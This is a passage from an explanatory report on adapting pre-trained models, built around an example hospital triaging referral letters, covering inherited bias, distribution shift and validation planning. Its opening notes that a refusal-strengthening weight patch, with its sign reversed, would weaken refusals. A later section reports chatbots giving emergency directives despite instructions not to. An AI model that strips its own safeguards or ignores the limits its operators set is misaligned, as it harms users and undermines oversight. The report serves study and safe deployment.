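where λ sets the strength. The part of the layer's output that lies along v becomes 1 + λ times as large, and the rest stays the same. With λ = 0.2, a value of 0.5 along v becomes 0.6. The patch is a small file that works on any fine-tune of the same original. The same file with its sign reversed would weaken refusals, so publishing it carries a risk.

Han and Takahashi compared it with two earlier patches on the eight small Llama models: SafetyLock, which adjusts activations while the model runs, and RESTA, which adds a set of weight changes to the whole model. The figures are average gains in points.

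| Patch | Refusing harmful requests | Answering harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyLock | 5.8 | −13.8 | −6.2 |
| RESTA | 5.9 | 1.6 | −0.5 |
| Han and Takahashi's | 8.5 | −2.1 | 0.0 |

RESTA had the mildest side effects. Han and Takahashi's patch improved safety the most, but it lowered the overall score of three of the eight models. On the 27-billion-weight Qwen models, it lowered scores on harmless requests by 7.6 points. For the small models, the safety gain could become a loss when the researchers relied on a single judge, so adopters should test a model after applying any of these patches.

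The hospital's easiest protection is to fine-tune using LoRA with a low learning rate and save versions regularly. It should keep the earliest version that labels letters accurately enough. If that version has lost some of the original model's refusals and the hospital wants to use it for chat, fine-tuning it on a few dozen refusal examples is a better first repair than a patch, preferably mixed with harmless letters on dangerous subjects so that the model doesn't learn to refuse those too. After this further fine-tuning, the hospital must repeat both its safety tests and its accuracy tests on the letters.

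## Biases inherited from the source model

A source model's bias can persist after adaptation, which researchers call bias transfer. For example, a fine-tuned model can refuse every request it refused before fine-tuning and still rank a letter about a woman below the same letter about a man. Researchers disagree about how much of an adapted model's bias comes from the source model and how much from the adopter's own data.

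### Biases that survived in image models

Salman and colleagues, who derived the result about unused features, also tested image networks. They added a yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled dataset, so that a model trained on it would associate the square with dogs. They then adapted the model to other datasets that contained no squares. When they added a square to test pictures, the adapted model misclassified them more often than a model whose ImageNet photographs had no squares.

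Adding the square to more of the dog photographs made the source model more sensitive to it, but did not consistently make the adapted model more sensitive. The strength of a bias in a source model therefore does not reliably predict how much of it an adapted model will inherit.

The researchers also tested more natural biases. In one source dataset, people appeared in photographs of dogs but never in photographs of cats. Another contained 4,000 old men and 4,000 young women but only 1,000 young men and 1,000 old women, which taught the model to judge age partly by sex. The table shows the results of adapting these models by linear probing, which retrains only the last layer, and by full fine-tuning.

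| Bias in the source model | Data used for adaptation | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square means dog | No squares | Persisted | Persisted, but weaker |
| Yellow square means dog | Squares spread evenly over all classes | Partly persisted | Removed |
| People mean dog | Dogs and cats, no people | Persisted | Persisted |
| Men look old, women young | Women only, half of them old | Persisted | Persisted |
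| Men look old, women young | Equal numbers of old and young men and women | Persisted | Persisted |

Balancing the new data worked for the square under full fine-tuning, but not for sex and age, even though there were as many balanced pictures as biased ones. A square in the corner may be easier to unlearn because it is unrelated to the rest of the picture, whereas the features that indicate a person's sex overlap with those that indicate age.

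Salman and colleagues also tested biases that nobody had deliberately planted. ImageNet has a class for chain-link fences, and models trained on it respond to the pattern. When the researchers drew a chain-link pattern over small photographs of animals and vehicles, models adapted from ImageNet assigned a disproportionate share of them to one class, while models trained from scratch on the small photographs did not.

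These experiments all used ResNet-18, a small network. When the researchers tested the yellow square on other architectures, the bias still transferred under linear probing, but after full fine-tuning those networks were more resistant to it than ResNet-18 was.

### Text classifiers that learned bias from the new data

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, came to a very different conclusion about RoBERTa, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. They fine-tuned it to identify people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed. For each occupation, they compared how often the classifier was right about biographies that had originally used "she" and those that had used "he". They also fine-tuned RoBERTa to flag toxic comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, and checked whether it wrongly flagged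 harmless comments that mentioned particular groups.

Changing the source model before fine-tuning made little difference to the occupation classifier's gender bias. After the researchers reduced the gender associations in RoBERTa's word representations, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon described as "he" as one described as "she". When they trained the classifier from random weights, without pre-training, the pattern of bias across the 28 occupations was nearly the same (a correlation of 0.93), so the training biographies alone were enough to produce it.

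However, the toxicity task provided evidence of bias transfer. Steed and colleagues removed every comment that mentioned an identity term, such as "gay", from the fine-tuning data. A classifier without pre-training then lost its earlier pattern of bias, but pre-trained RoBERTa largely kept its own, with a correlation of 0.93 between the patterns before and after the removal. The researchers suspect that RoBERTa had learned from web text to associate these terms with insults.

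*Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (Baksi, Singh and Joshi, 2024), a study from the bank Wells Fargo, repeated the experiments with BERT and obtained similar results. In both studies, balancing the number of "he" and "she" biographies in each occupation barely changed the bias. But when Baksi and colleagues removed 75 words closely related to "he" and "she", the pre-trained classifier became less biased for every occupation. The paper's title overstates its findings, because removing identity terms from the toxicity data again failed to correct the pre-trained model.

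### Prompting leaves most of the bias in place

In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple (2025) studied four chat models with 7 to 70 billion weights. They used 3,160 sentences in which a pronoun refers to one of two people, each identified by occupation. For each occupation, they measured how much more often the model chose it when the pronoun was male than when it was female. They did this first by letting the model continue the text, then by prompting it with a multiple-choice question.

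Across 40 occupations, the two sets of results correlated at 0.94 or higher in every model. On a separate question-answering test, the correlation was at least 0.98 for age but could be as low as 0.42 for nationality.

The researchers also tried several prompts intended to reduce bias. One of the two most effective prompts began by replacing details that might evoke a stereotype with neutral placeholders. The other stated the opposite of the usual stereotypes, for example that all flutists are men. The table gives the correlation with the model's original gender bias.

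| Model | Ordinary prompt | Neutral placeholders | Opposite stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 0.98 | 0.69 | −0.62 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 0.94 | 0.88 | −0.80 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.98 | 0.95 | −0.56 |
| Falcon, 40 billion | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

A negative correlation means the model now tends to favour the other sex for each occupation, so it is not a sign of fairness. In the smaller Llama model, neutral placeholders reduced the average bias from about 27% to 6%, while opposite stereotypes reduced it only to 18%. Asking that model to reconsider its answer did not reduce the bias.

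### Why the studies disagree

The method of adaptation explains much of the conflict. Prompting and linear probing leave the source model's features unchanged, so a bias can easily survive, whereas full fine-tuning can change them, depending on the new data. But even full fine-tuning does not always reduce bias. *Where Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Become Unfair?* (2026) found that fine-tuning speech models for transcription had a negligible effect on bias between groups of speakers, even with a training method designed to improve fairness.

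The studies also used different models and datasets. RoBERTa and BERT have little more than 100 million weights, and they could learn occupational stereotypes from scratch from hundreds of thousands of biographies. Sivakumar and colleagues gave much larger models at most 100 examples in a prompt. The hospital's 20,000 letters fall between these amounts, so neither result applies directly to its case.

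The choice of metric also affects the correlation. Steed and colleagues measured the source model's bias by the probability it assigned to sentences such as "she is a surgeon", and the classifier's bias by its errors on biographies. Measures this different may correlate weakly even if the bias has not changed. Sivakumar and colleagues used the same measure before and after prompting, which makes the comparison fairer but also makes a high correlation more likely.

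Correlation does not measure the size of a bias. If a remedy reduces a model's preferences for men in four occupations from 40, 20, −20 and −40 points to 4, 2, −2 and −4, the bias falls by 90% but the correlation is still exactly 1. Similarly, an ordinary prompt reduced the average bias in the largest Llama model from 22% to 10%, while the correlation stayed at 0.94.

Correlation also does not show that the source model caused the bias. In the biography experiment, RoBERTa's original bias had a weak positive association with the classifier's bias and explained only 3% of the variation. When Steed and colleagues also accounted for the share of "she" biographies in each occupation, the two factors together explained 50%, and the association with RoBERTa's original bias became slightly negative. The source model and the biographies both reflected the same facts about who works as a nurse or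 a surgeon, which could make their biases look causally linked. Sivakumar and colleagues explicitly make no causal claim.

### Experiments on cause in generative models

To test whether a bias comes from the source model or the fine-tuning data, researchers can vary one and keep the other fixed. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, did this with two language models, OLMo and T5, and two sets of instruction data. They trained adapters for all four combinations, three times each, and measured 32 biases. Most were errors of reasoning, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate", rather than prejudices about groups.

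The fine-tuned models resembled each other more when they shared a source model than when they shared fine-tuning data. On a scale from −1 to 1 for how clearly the models formed groups, grouping by source model scored 0.104 and grouping by data scored 0.028. The source model therefore had the larger influence, but both scores are low, so it did not determine every result. The researchers found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fully fine-tuned.

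Before fine-tuning, neither OLMo nor T5 showed a significant tendency to judge valid arguments by whether the conclusion was believable. After each was fine-tuned on its own instruction data, OLMo scored −0.32 on this bias and T5 scored 0.50. When the researchers swapped the two datasets, most of the models kept the direction of bias associated with their source model. An adopter could therefore test a source model, find no bias, and still inherit a disposition that fine-tuning brings out.

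Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, examined social stereotypes in more than 780 saved versions of models with up to 13 billion weights. In a small OLMo 2 model, stereotyping rose most sharply during the first 7% of pre-training. It then stayed fairly stable, including during the later training that turned the model into a chat assistant.

They also tested whether chat training had changed the way the bias worked inside three small models. They added noise to the word that identified a group, which weakened the model's preference for a stereotyped sentence, and then restored its internal activations one position at a time. The share of the preference that each restoration recovers is

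recovery = (restored − noisy) / (original − noisy)

If the preference is 0.10 originally, 0.02 with noise and 0.08 after restoration, then restoration recovers 0.06 of the 0.08 lost, or 75%. Activations copied from the base model into the chat model restored the preference about as well as the chat model's own activations did, and copying in the other direction gave similar results. These results are good evidence that chat training left the mechanism largely intact.

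The strength of the bias did change somewhat. Stereotyping about professions rose by 14% in OLMo 2 and fell by 9% in Llama 3.2. The 2024 version of *How Far Can Bias Go?* (2026) likewise found that instruction tuning partly reduced occupational gender bias but left the overall stereotypes in place. These studies cover general chat training. An adopter's narrower fine-tuning might have a stronger effect on the biases relevant to its task.

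### How to test for an inherited bias

The hospital can run a counterfactual test for inherited bias by changing one detail in a letter and checking whether the urgency label changes.

The hospital first lists characteristics that should not affect urgency, especially any that do not vary across the letters in its archive. Suppose a hostel for asylum seekers has just opened nearby, so no letter in the archive mentions it. The hospital decides to test whether mentioning the hostel or changing the patient's sex affects urgency.

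It then chooses 400 letters about chest pain and makes two versions of each, one about a man and one about a woman. Because sex can be medically relevant, a doctor excludes any pair whose two versions don't deserve the same urgency. For the second test, the hospital adds a sentence to each letter saying that the patient lives in the hostel. As a control, it adds a sentence of the same length about an ordinary street, because any extra sentence might affect the label. Sivakumar and colleagues used a similar control, adding irrelevant statements such as "all people are alive", and found that these barely changed the bias.

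The test letters should include many borderline cases, because a bias may not show in clear ones. In the smaller Llama model, the average gender bias was 49% when the pronoun was ambiguous and 7% when it was clear. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) reports a similar problem in models that interpret pictures. They handled gender well when it was clearly visible, but when it was not, some described florists and nurses as male despite associating those jobs with women internally.

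The hospital runs the same tests on a language model from an unrelated family and a simple classifier with no pre-training, both trained on the same archive. The invented results are below.

| System | Man ranked more urgent | Woman ranked more urgent | Hostel lowered urgency | Hostel raised urgency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's model | 38 | 10 | 44 | 6 |
| Model from another family | 15 | 11 | 12 | 9 |
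| Classifier with no pre-training | 13 | 12 | 8 | 8 |

The hospital's model gave the two versions different labels in 48 of the 400 pairs, favouring one sex in 38 and the other in 10. A model with no preference would split them about evenly, and the chance of a split at least this uneven would be less than 1 in 10,000. The net effect is 28 letters, or 7 percentage points. The control sentence lowered the urgency of nine letters and raised it for eight, so the extra length does not explain the effect of mentioning the hostel.

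All three systems learned from the same nurses' labels, but only one has a large gap between men and women, so the source model is a more likely cause than the labels. If all three had shown the gap, the hospital would have had more reason to suspect the labels, and changing the source model would probably not have helped. The classifier with no pre-training is a useful comparison because two unrelated language models could have learned the same stereotype from the web.

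The hospital should also compare outcomes on real letters, since those about men and women may differ in ways that swapping the patient's gender does not reproduce. Suppose the nurses marked 400 of the 2,000 held-out letters as urgent or emergency, half of them about women. The model recognises 190 of the 200 about men and 176 of the 200 about women. This shows that women would wait longer in practice, though it doesn't identify the cause.

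An adopter that has no record of people's sex may be able to estimate it from the text. Baksi and colleagues scored the words in each biography by how strongly they were associated with women, and the biography's average score predicted the recorded gender with 96% accuracy.

Developers should fine-tune each language model several times before blaming the source model for bias, because chance can also affect bias. Yahia and colleagues compared ten models that differed only in the random seed used for pre-training. The models' overall scores on one bias test varied by 4 points, but their scores for bias about physical appearance varied by 19. Itzhak and colleagues also saw moderate variation between fine-tuning runs.

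### Remedies for each method of adaptation

| Method | What to try first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A fairer source model, then a tested prompt | No prompt worked consistently across models |
| Linear probing | A fairer source model | Balanced data may leave the bias in the fixed features |
| Adapter | Corrected training data, or a fairness term in the loss | Mixed results, and the fairness term often needs group labels |
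| Full fine-tuning | Training examples that contradict the bias | May not remove biases tied to many features |

Fine-tuning a model might produce fairer results than only prompting it. In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026), which used tabular data, fine-tuned models were significantly fairer than prompted ones in 72.2% of comparisons. Correcting the training data with established methods before fine-tuning reduced three measures of disparity by a further 39–45%. The hospital can't assume that the same methods would work as well on letters, which are free text.

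Evidence on adapters is less consistent. *On Fairness of Task Arithmetic* (2025) cites one study in which LoRA performed about as well as full fine-tuning across groups, and another in which it preserved unwanted biases. An adopter can add a term to the loss that penalises differences between groups, but *Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Adaptation Under Demographic Privacy Constraints* (2025) notes that earlier methods that do this require data on each person's group. The paper explores a way for adopters to train a fair adapter without access to that data.

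Developers can also reduce the bias in a source model before adapting it. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) first fine-tuned a model with an objective that reduced bias, then fine-tuned it normally on another task. The final model was often less biased than one fine-tuned without the first step. Steed and colleagues had less success when they adjusted only the word representations, so the benefit probably depends on how thoroughly the first step changes the model. A provider could do this once for all its adopters, but it would have to know which biases matter to them.

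The hospital could add sex-swapped copies of its training letters with the same labels, leaving out letters where sex is medically relevant. Because the model would then see both sexes in the same context, this is more promising than balancing the number of letters about men and women, an approach that failed in the biography experiments. Deleting every word that reveals a patient's sex would be a poor remedy, because doctors sometimes need that information to judge urgency. The hospital could also add mentions of the hostel to letters of every urgency.

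It should make these copies by replacing words rather than asking a language model to write new letters. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) found that repeated training on model-written biographies increased disparities between groups even as the usual measure of language quality improved. The effect was strongest when models trained on their own output.

Since the hospital uses LoRA, it can't be confident that the extra letters will work, and it must repeat the counterfactual tests on pairs not used in training. Switching to the model from the other family may be easier, because the hospital has already fine-tuned it for the comparison. If that model labels letters almost as accurately, it would be reasonable to accept a small loss of accuracy to remove most of the gap between men and women. But it would be a new source model, so the hospital would have to check its lineage, files,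 hidden behaviours and safeguards before using it on patients.

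## Checking that a model is valid for a new purpose

A model can treat every group of patients alike and still be unfit for its new purpose. The provider's scores on exam questions and programming do not show how well the hospital's model recognises urgent referral letters. The hospital's figure of 94% applies only to one archive of letters and one group of nurses.

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was tested on and the data it receives in use. The most direct way to measure its effect is external validation, testing the model on data from a setting not used to build it. Many researchers skip this step. Only 18.8% of the studies in *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* had done it. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury* found that a third of its studies had. AUROC, the chance that a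 model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, was often 0.05 to 0.1 lower on the external data.

An average can hide which kind of error has increased. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a model flags, and specificity is the share of other cases that it correctly doesn't flag. In all six studies in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, models performed worse on outside data. One model's accuracy fell only from 92.3% to 91.1%. Another kept its sensitivity when researchers tested it on older trauma patients, but its specificity fell from 94% to 70%, so it raised false alarms five times as often.

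### Changed inputs

*NeuroPlast* tested two image models on outside data without retraining them. The first was trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays of children in Guangzhou. Its accuracy fell from 97.9% to 79.5% on images from Qatar and Bangladesh. It still detected 99.4% of pneumonia cases but wrongly flagged about 40% of normal X-rays. The second, a skin model trained on images from Vienna, detected 45.2% of melanomas there but only 18.6% in Barcelona.

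The X-ray model's AUROC on the outside images was 0.949, so it still ranked most cases correctly, and a different threshold might have fixed much of the problem. Suppose the hospital's model gives each letter a probability of being urgent and flags anything above 0.5. If a new clinic's short letters lower every probability by 0.2, the clinic's letters keep the same order and the same AUROC, but the model misses every urgent letter that would have scored between 0.5 and 0.7. *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026) describes the same problem in pathology. When laboratories rescan slides on a different machine, AUROC stays largely stable but the probabilities shift, which changes the sensitivity at a fixed threshold.

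Changed inputs do not always reduce a model's performance by much. *Cardiac magnetic resonance imaging-large language model Meta AI* tested a fine-tuned language model on heart-scan reports from outside the hospital's main campus. The summaries in these reports were about a third shorter and the mix of conditions was different, but the model performed only slightly worse on most conditions.

### A rarer condition

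As with scans for rare backdoors, the model's alarms are less reliable when urgent cases are rarer, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Suppose both rates are 90%, and the hospital receives 1,000 letters from family doctors, 20% of them urgent, and 1,000 from a screening clinic, 2% of them urgent. About 69% of the alarms on the family doctors' letters would be correct, compared with about 16% of those on the clinic's letters.

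| | Family doctors | Screening clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent letters | 200 | 20 |
| Urgent letters flagged | 180 | 18 |
| Other letters flagged | 80 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 69% | 16% |

In general, with sensitivity s, specificity c and a share p of urgent cases,

share of alarms that are right = sp / (sp + (1 − c)(1 − p))

Accuracy is 90% in both settings, so the hospital would not notice the problem by checking accuracy. Nurses who find that five alarms in six are false may start to ignore them.

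If only the frequency of urgent letters has changed, the hospital can correct the model's probabilities without retraining it. Among the family doctors' letters, the odds that an alarm is right are 180 to 80, or 2.25. The odds that any letter is urgent are 0.25 there and about 0.02 at the clinic, which is lower by a factor of 0.082. Multiplying 2.25 by this factor gives odds of 0.18, or 16% again. But the correction assumes that urgent letters look alike in both sources, and that non-urgent letters do too. As *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* points out, a new scanner breaks that assumption, and a new letter template could do the same.

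### A different meaning for the label

Two organisations can use the same word for different things. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) compared the same scores from one model, covering 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts, with three definitions of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUROC |
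|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reports | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

The hospital had trained the model on Sepsis-3, yet AUROC was highest for SEP-1, so a high score on a new label is not evidence that the model was built to predict it. The referral model predicts how a nurse would label a letter. If managers began using it to predict which patients will need a bed, the 94% figure would be almost no evidence of its accuracy at that task.

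### Shortcuts and familiar test data

A model takes a shortcut when it relies on something that happens to accompany the right answer. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a skin-cancer model that relied heavily on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious moles. Those marks would be missing if the model were used on patients before a surgeon had examined them.

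Shortcuts are a particular danger with foundation models, large pre-trained models meant for many tasks. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten foundation models that analyse tissue slides. Their features predicted a slide's medical centre more accurately than its cancer type. When classifiers built on these features made mistakes, they tended to confuse a slide with slides of other cancers from the same centre. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a later comparison of 20 models in which none was fully robust, even after researchers corrected both the images and the features for differences between centres.

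One cause may be the training data. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) explains that in a large public archive of cancer slides, each site code belongs to one institution and one type of cancer. A model that recognises the site can therefore infer the type of cancer without analysing the cells.

The same paper tried to remove this weakness from seven pathology models. It trained LoRA adapters on images of matching tissue prepared with different stains and scanners, so that the model would give matching images similar features. It measured success with a robustness index,

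index = A / (A + B)

where A counts close matches between slides of the same class from different centres, and B counts close matches between slides of different classes from the same centre. With 80 matches of the first kind and 20 of the second, the index is 0.8. The index rose for every model, from 0.470 to 0.836 for the weakest and from 0.861 to 0.909 for the strongest. These gains are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used the same benchmark to choose which saved version of each adapter to keep. But average performance also improved for all seven on 38 separate classification tasks. For several models, however, the probabilities became less accurate, so an adopter who uses such an adapter has to set its thresholds again.

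A test result can also be too high because the test data resembles the pre-training data. The developers of RETFound, a foundation model for retinal photographs, used UK Biobank, a large British health study, to test how well the model predicts diseases elsewhere in the body. Their pre-training images came from the same study, according to *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care*. Keeping the test images separate does not remove the overlap in population, cameras and procedures. The overlap can be more direct with a chat model, because its pre-training data may include a public exam and its answers.

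### Models that score the same on one test and differ in use

Some failures happen without any fault in the training data. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. The two-feature classifier was a simple example, since it would have scored 94% whether its second weight was 3, 0 or −50.

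D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet model ten times to detect diabetic eye disease, changing only the random starting values. The ten models performed similarly on the standard test of 3,712 images. Their AUROCs varied more on 287 images from a camera type absent from the training data, and the smaller sample was unlikely to fully explain this (p = 0.007). Two of the models gave equally reliable probabilities on the four familiar camera types, but their reliability clearly differed on the fifth.

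The effect also appears when all the models start from the same pre-trained weights. The researchers fine-tuned one large image model 30 times. The resulting models averaged 86.2% accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On photographs with severely altered contrast, the average fell to 46.2% and the standard deviation rose to 1.9 points. A model's rank on the ordinary photographs poorly predicted its rank on the altered ones.

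One genetics experiment compared 1,000 versions of a score that predicts pressure in the eye, each using different but closely related genetic markers. The versions performed about equally well on British participants in a health study. Their performance varied much more on participants from other backgrounds, and its correlation with their performance on British participants was only 0.135.

Underspecification needs a different fix from a shortcut such as the ink marks. Every well-trained model would probably learn to use the marks, so the adopter has to change the data. If the models give different results, at least one may already behave well. The hospital could fine-tune its model five or ten times, test every version on letters unlike those in the archive, and keep the best. It would then need a fresh set of letters for the final test, because the chosen version may have scored best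 by chance.

### How much pre-training helps with medical images

*Transfusion* (Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) tested whether, as developers often assume, a source model with better general scores will also do better on their task. The researchers used networks pre-trained on ImageNet, which contains mostly everyday photographs. They trained each network to find diabetic eye disease, once from pre-trained weights and once from random ones, using either a full dataset of about 200,000 images or only 5,000. The table gives AUROC, except in the second column.

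| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet | Full data, random start | Full data, pre-trained | 5,000 images, random start | 5,000 images, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 23.6 million weights | 92% | 0.964 | 0.967 | 0.922 | 0.946 |
| Simple network, 8.5 million | 78% | 0.962 | 0.962 | 0.936 | 0.939 |
| Simple network, 1.1 million | 74% | 0.958 | 0.958 | Not tested | Not tested |

With plenty of training images, pre-training made little difference, and a network with a twentieth of the weights did almost as well as the large one. Pre-training helped more when there were only 5,000 images, but mainly for the large network. Accuracy on ImageNet was a poor predictor of accuracy on eye images.

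Pre-training on medical images can help more, especially in a new setting. In *Real-World Benchmarking and Validation of Foundation Model Transformers for Endometrial Cancer Subtyping*, Wagner, Cosgrove and colleagues (2025) built classifiers that sort womb cancers into four molecular subtypes from ordinary slides. They trained and tested the classifiers on public data from 815 patients, then tested them on 720 patients from an independent group. The figures are average AUROCs.

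| Source model | Public data | Independent patients |
|---|---|---|
| Four older networks pre-trained on ImageNet | 0.715–0.829 | 0.528–0.588 |
| Transformer pre-trained on ImageNet | 0.760 | 0.626 |
| Five pathology foundation models | 0.799–0.860 | 0.667–0.780 |

The best of the older networks nearly matched the pathology models on the public data but did little better than guessing on the new patients. It differed from the pathology models both in pre-training and in how the researchers combined the parts of each slide. The ImageNet transformer is a fairer comparison, and it also did worse than the pathology models.

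Even the best pathology models are not ready to replace molecular tests. None averaged more than 52.5% accuracy across the four subtypes on the new patients, where guessing would give 25%. Some of the drop may come from the labels, because the new patients' subtypes were determined with cheaper tests that do not agree perfectly with those behind the original classification. The best model on the public data was not the best on the new patients, though the gap was small. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) also found pathology foundation models more robust than older networks, but the largest were no more robust than mid-sized ones.

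### A sepsis model in four health systems

The Epic sepsis model shows that a supplier's result can be accurate but leave out what a hospital needs to know. Epic, which makes software for patient records, released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. External validations then found AUROCs from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

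Epic released a second version in 2022 that each hospital can fine-tune on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits to four health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it. They set each system's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Threshold (0–100) | Specificity | Share of alarms that were right |
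|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

The second version did better than the first at all four sites, and its AUROCs were close to or above the 0.83–0.86 that Epic had reported. But at least 74% of alarms were false at every site. At Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have missed more than 40% of its sepsis cases. The frequency of sepsis alone doesn't explain the differences in how reliable the alarms were, because MetroHealth had the lowest rate of sepsis but more reliable alarms than Michigan.

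The researchers also followed Epic's advice to leave out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The model gives no usable warning for them, so although it caught 60% of the remaining 70%, it caught only about 42% of all cases.

### General chatbots as medical advisers

These image and sepsis models had a medical purpose, but people also use general chatbots for medical decisions that the providers' disclaimers rule out. EMARKETER's *Watchdog raises concerns over consumer use of health AI chatbots* reports that ECRI, a non-profit that studies patient safety, ranked chatbot misuse first on its list of health technology hazards for 2026.

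Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested whether instructions can keep a chatbot within a permitted use. They told 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Llama 3 to support a doctor's judgement without giving specific directives, especially in emergencies. US guidance treats software that gives such directives as a medical device. The researchers then presented the models with five emergencies, including a cardiac arrest and an opioid overdose, five times each.

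GPT-4 gave a specific diagnosis or treatment in all 25 answers, and Llama 3 did so in 52%. Adding 48 examples of permitted and forbidden answers to the instructions did not change either rate. Neither model's final answers broke the rule on questions about preventive care, so a tester who asked only those questions would have concluded that the instructions worked.

The study tested whether models stay within limits, and it provides much less evidence on the quality of their advice. Weissman and colleagues judged every suggestion clinically appropriate, but their examples include Llama 3 recommending aspirin for anaphylaxis and for an opioid overdose, neither of which aspirin treats. They tested only two models, both now old. Showing users only the urgency label would enforce the hospital's limits more reliably than instructing the model to follow them.

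### The case for off-label use

A model may still work well for a use that its provider did not test. *Large language models for pneumonia detection in radiology reports via text analysis* tested several general open-weight models on radiologists' reports without training them for the task. The best, a Gemma model with 27 billion weights, classified 89.2% of reports correctly and did better than two much larger models. Giving it relevant reference material raised its accuracy to 96.4%, and it then missed almost no cases. *Bridging the gap* cites another comparison, in which a language model correctly diagnosed 57% of complex cases, compared with 36% for readers of a medical journal.

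A specialised product may not come with better evidence. The Medical Republic's *AI health tools not actually tested on health outcomes* reports that of 1,357 AI devices registered with the FDA, only three had been tested for whether they improve patients' health. Waiting for a specialised product also delays any benefit. If urgent letters now sit unread for two days, a model that moves most of them to the front of the queue within minutes could prevent harm even if it misses a few, provided that nurses still read the rest as quickly as before.

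This argument is strongest for tasks close to what general models do well. In a study of eye injuries cited in *Large language models for primary care ophthalmic education*, a version of GPT-4 was right in 94–98% of cases when it received only written records, but in only 63% when the researchers added photographs. Gillette, Lu and Heston (2025) found in *Large Language Models Perform at Chance Level* that general chatbots could not distinguish between bacterial, viral and normal chest X-rays of children. Newer models may do better with images, but the adopter has to test that for its own task. The hospital's task involves only text, so the model is worth trying, but it still needs validation.

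### A validation plan for the hospital

The hospital should first write down a claim that a test could prove wrong. For example, it might claim that, among letters from local family doctors about adult patients, the model flags at least 95% of those that two senior nurses consider urgent, and that at least half of its flags are right. The claim should also state how staff will use the labels and which letters the model will not handle.

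It then needs local cases that match the claim. *Beyond AUC* distinguishes three kinds of test: on later data from the same place, on data from other places, and on different kinds of patient. The hospital will use the model only on its own letters, so recent letters from every clinic that sends them matter more than letters from another city. A company that sells the model to many hospitals would need all three kinds of test. The nurses who label the test letters should not see the model's answers, and a doctor should check some labels against what later happened to the patients.

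The hospital should choose its threshold on one set of letters, record it, and test it on another. If it tries twenty thresholds on the test letters and reports the best result, that result will overstate how well the model works on new letters. Dutta and colleagues, for example, set targets for their thresholds in advance, such as catching at least 80% of sepsis cases.

The number of letters depends on how small a failure rate the hospital needs to rule out. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible:

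r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With no failures in 300 cases, r, the upper bound on the failure rate, is about 1%. If only 15 of those cases were about children, the bound for children is about 18%. A model that missed one urgent child in ten would still have about a 21% chance of making no mistakes on those 15. If a failure means missing an urgent letter, only urgent letters count as cases. To obtain 300 urgent letters, the hospital would need about 1,500 letters from family doctors or about 15,000 from the screening clinic. For small groups, it should search its records for urgent letters rather than rely on a random sample.

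Separate results also matter for large groups. The sepsis model in Massachusetts had an AUROC of 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. In 68% of visits, the patient went home from that department. These patients very rarely had sepsis, and such easy cases raised the overall AUROC. The hospital should report its results by clinic, age, sex and length of letter, and repeat its tests for inherited bias.

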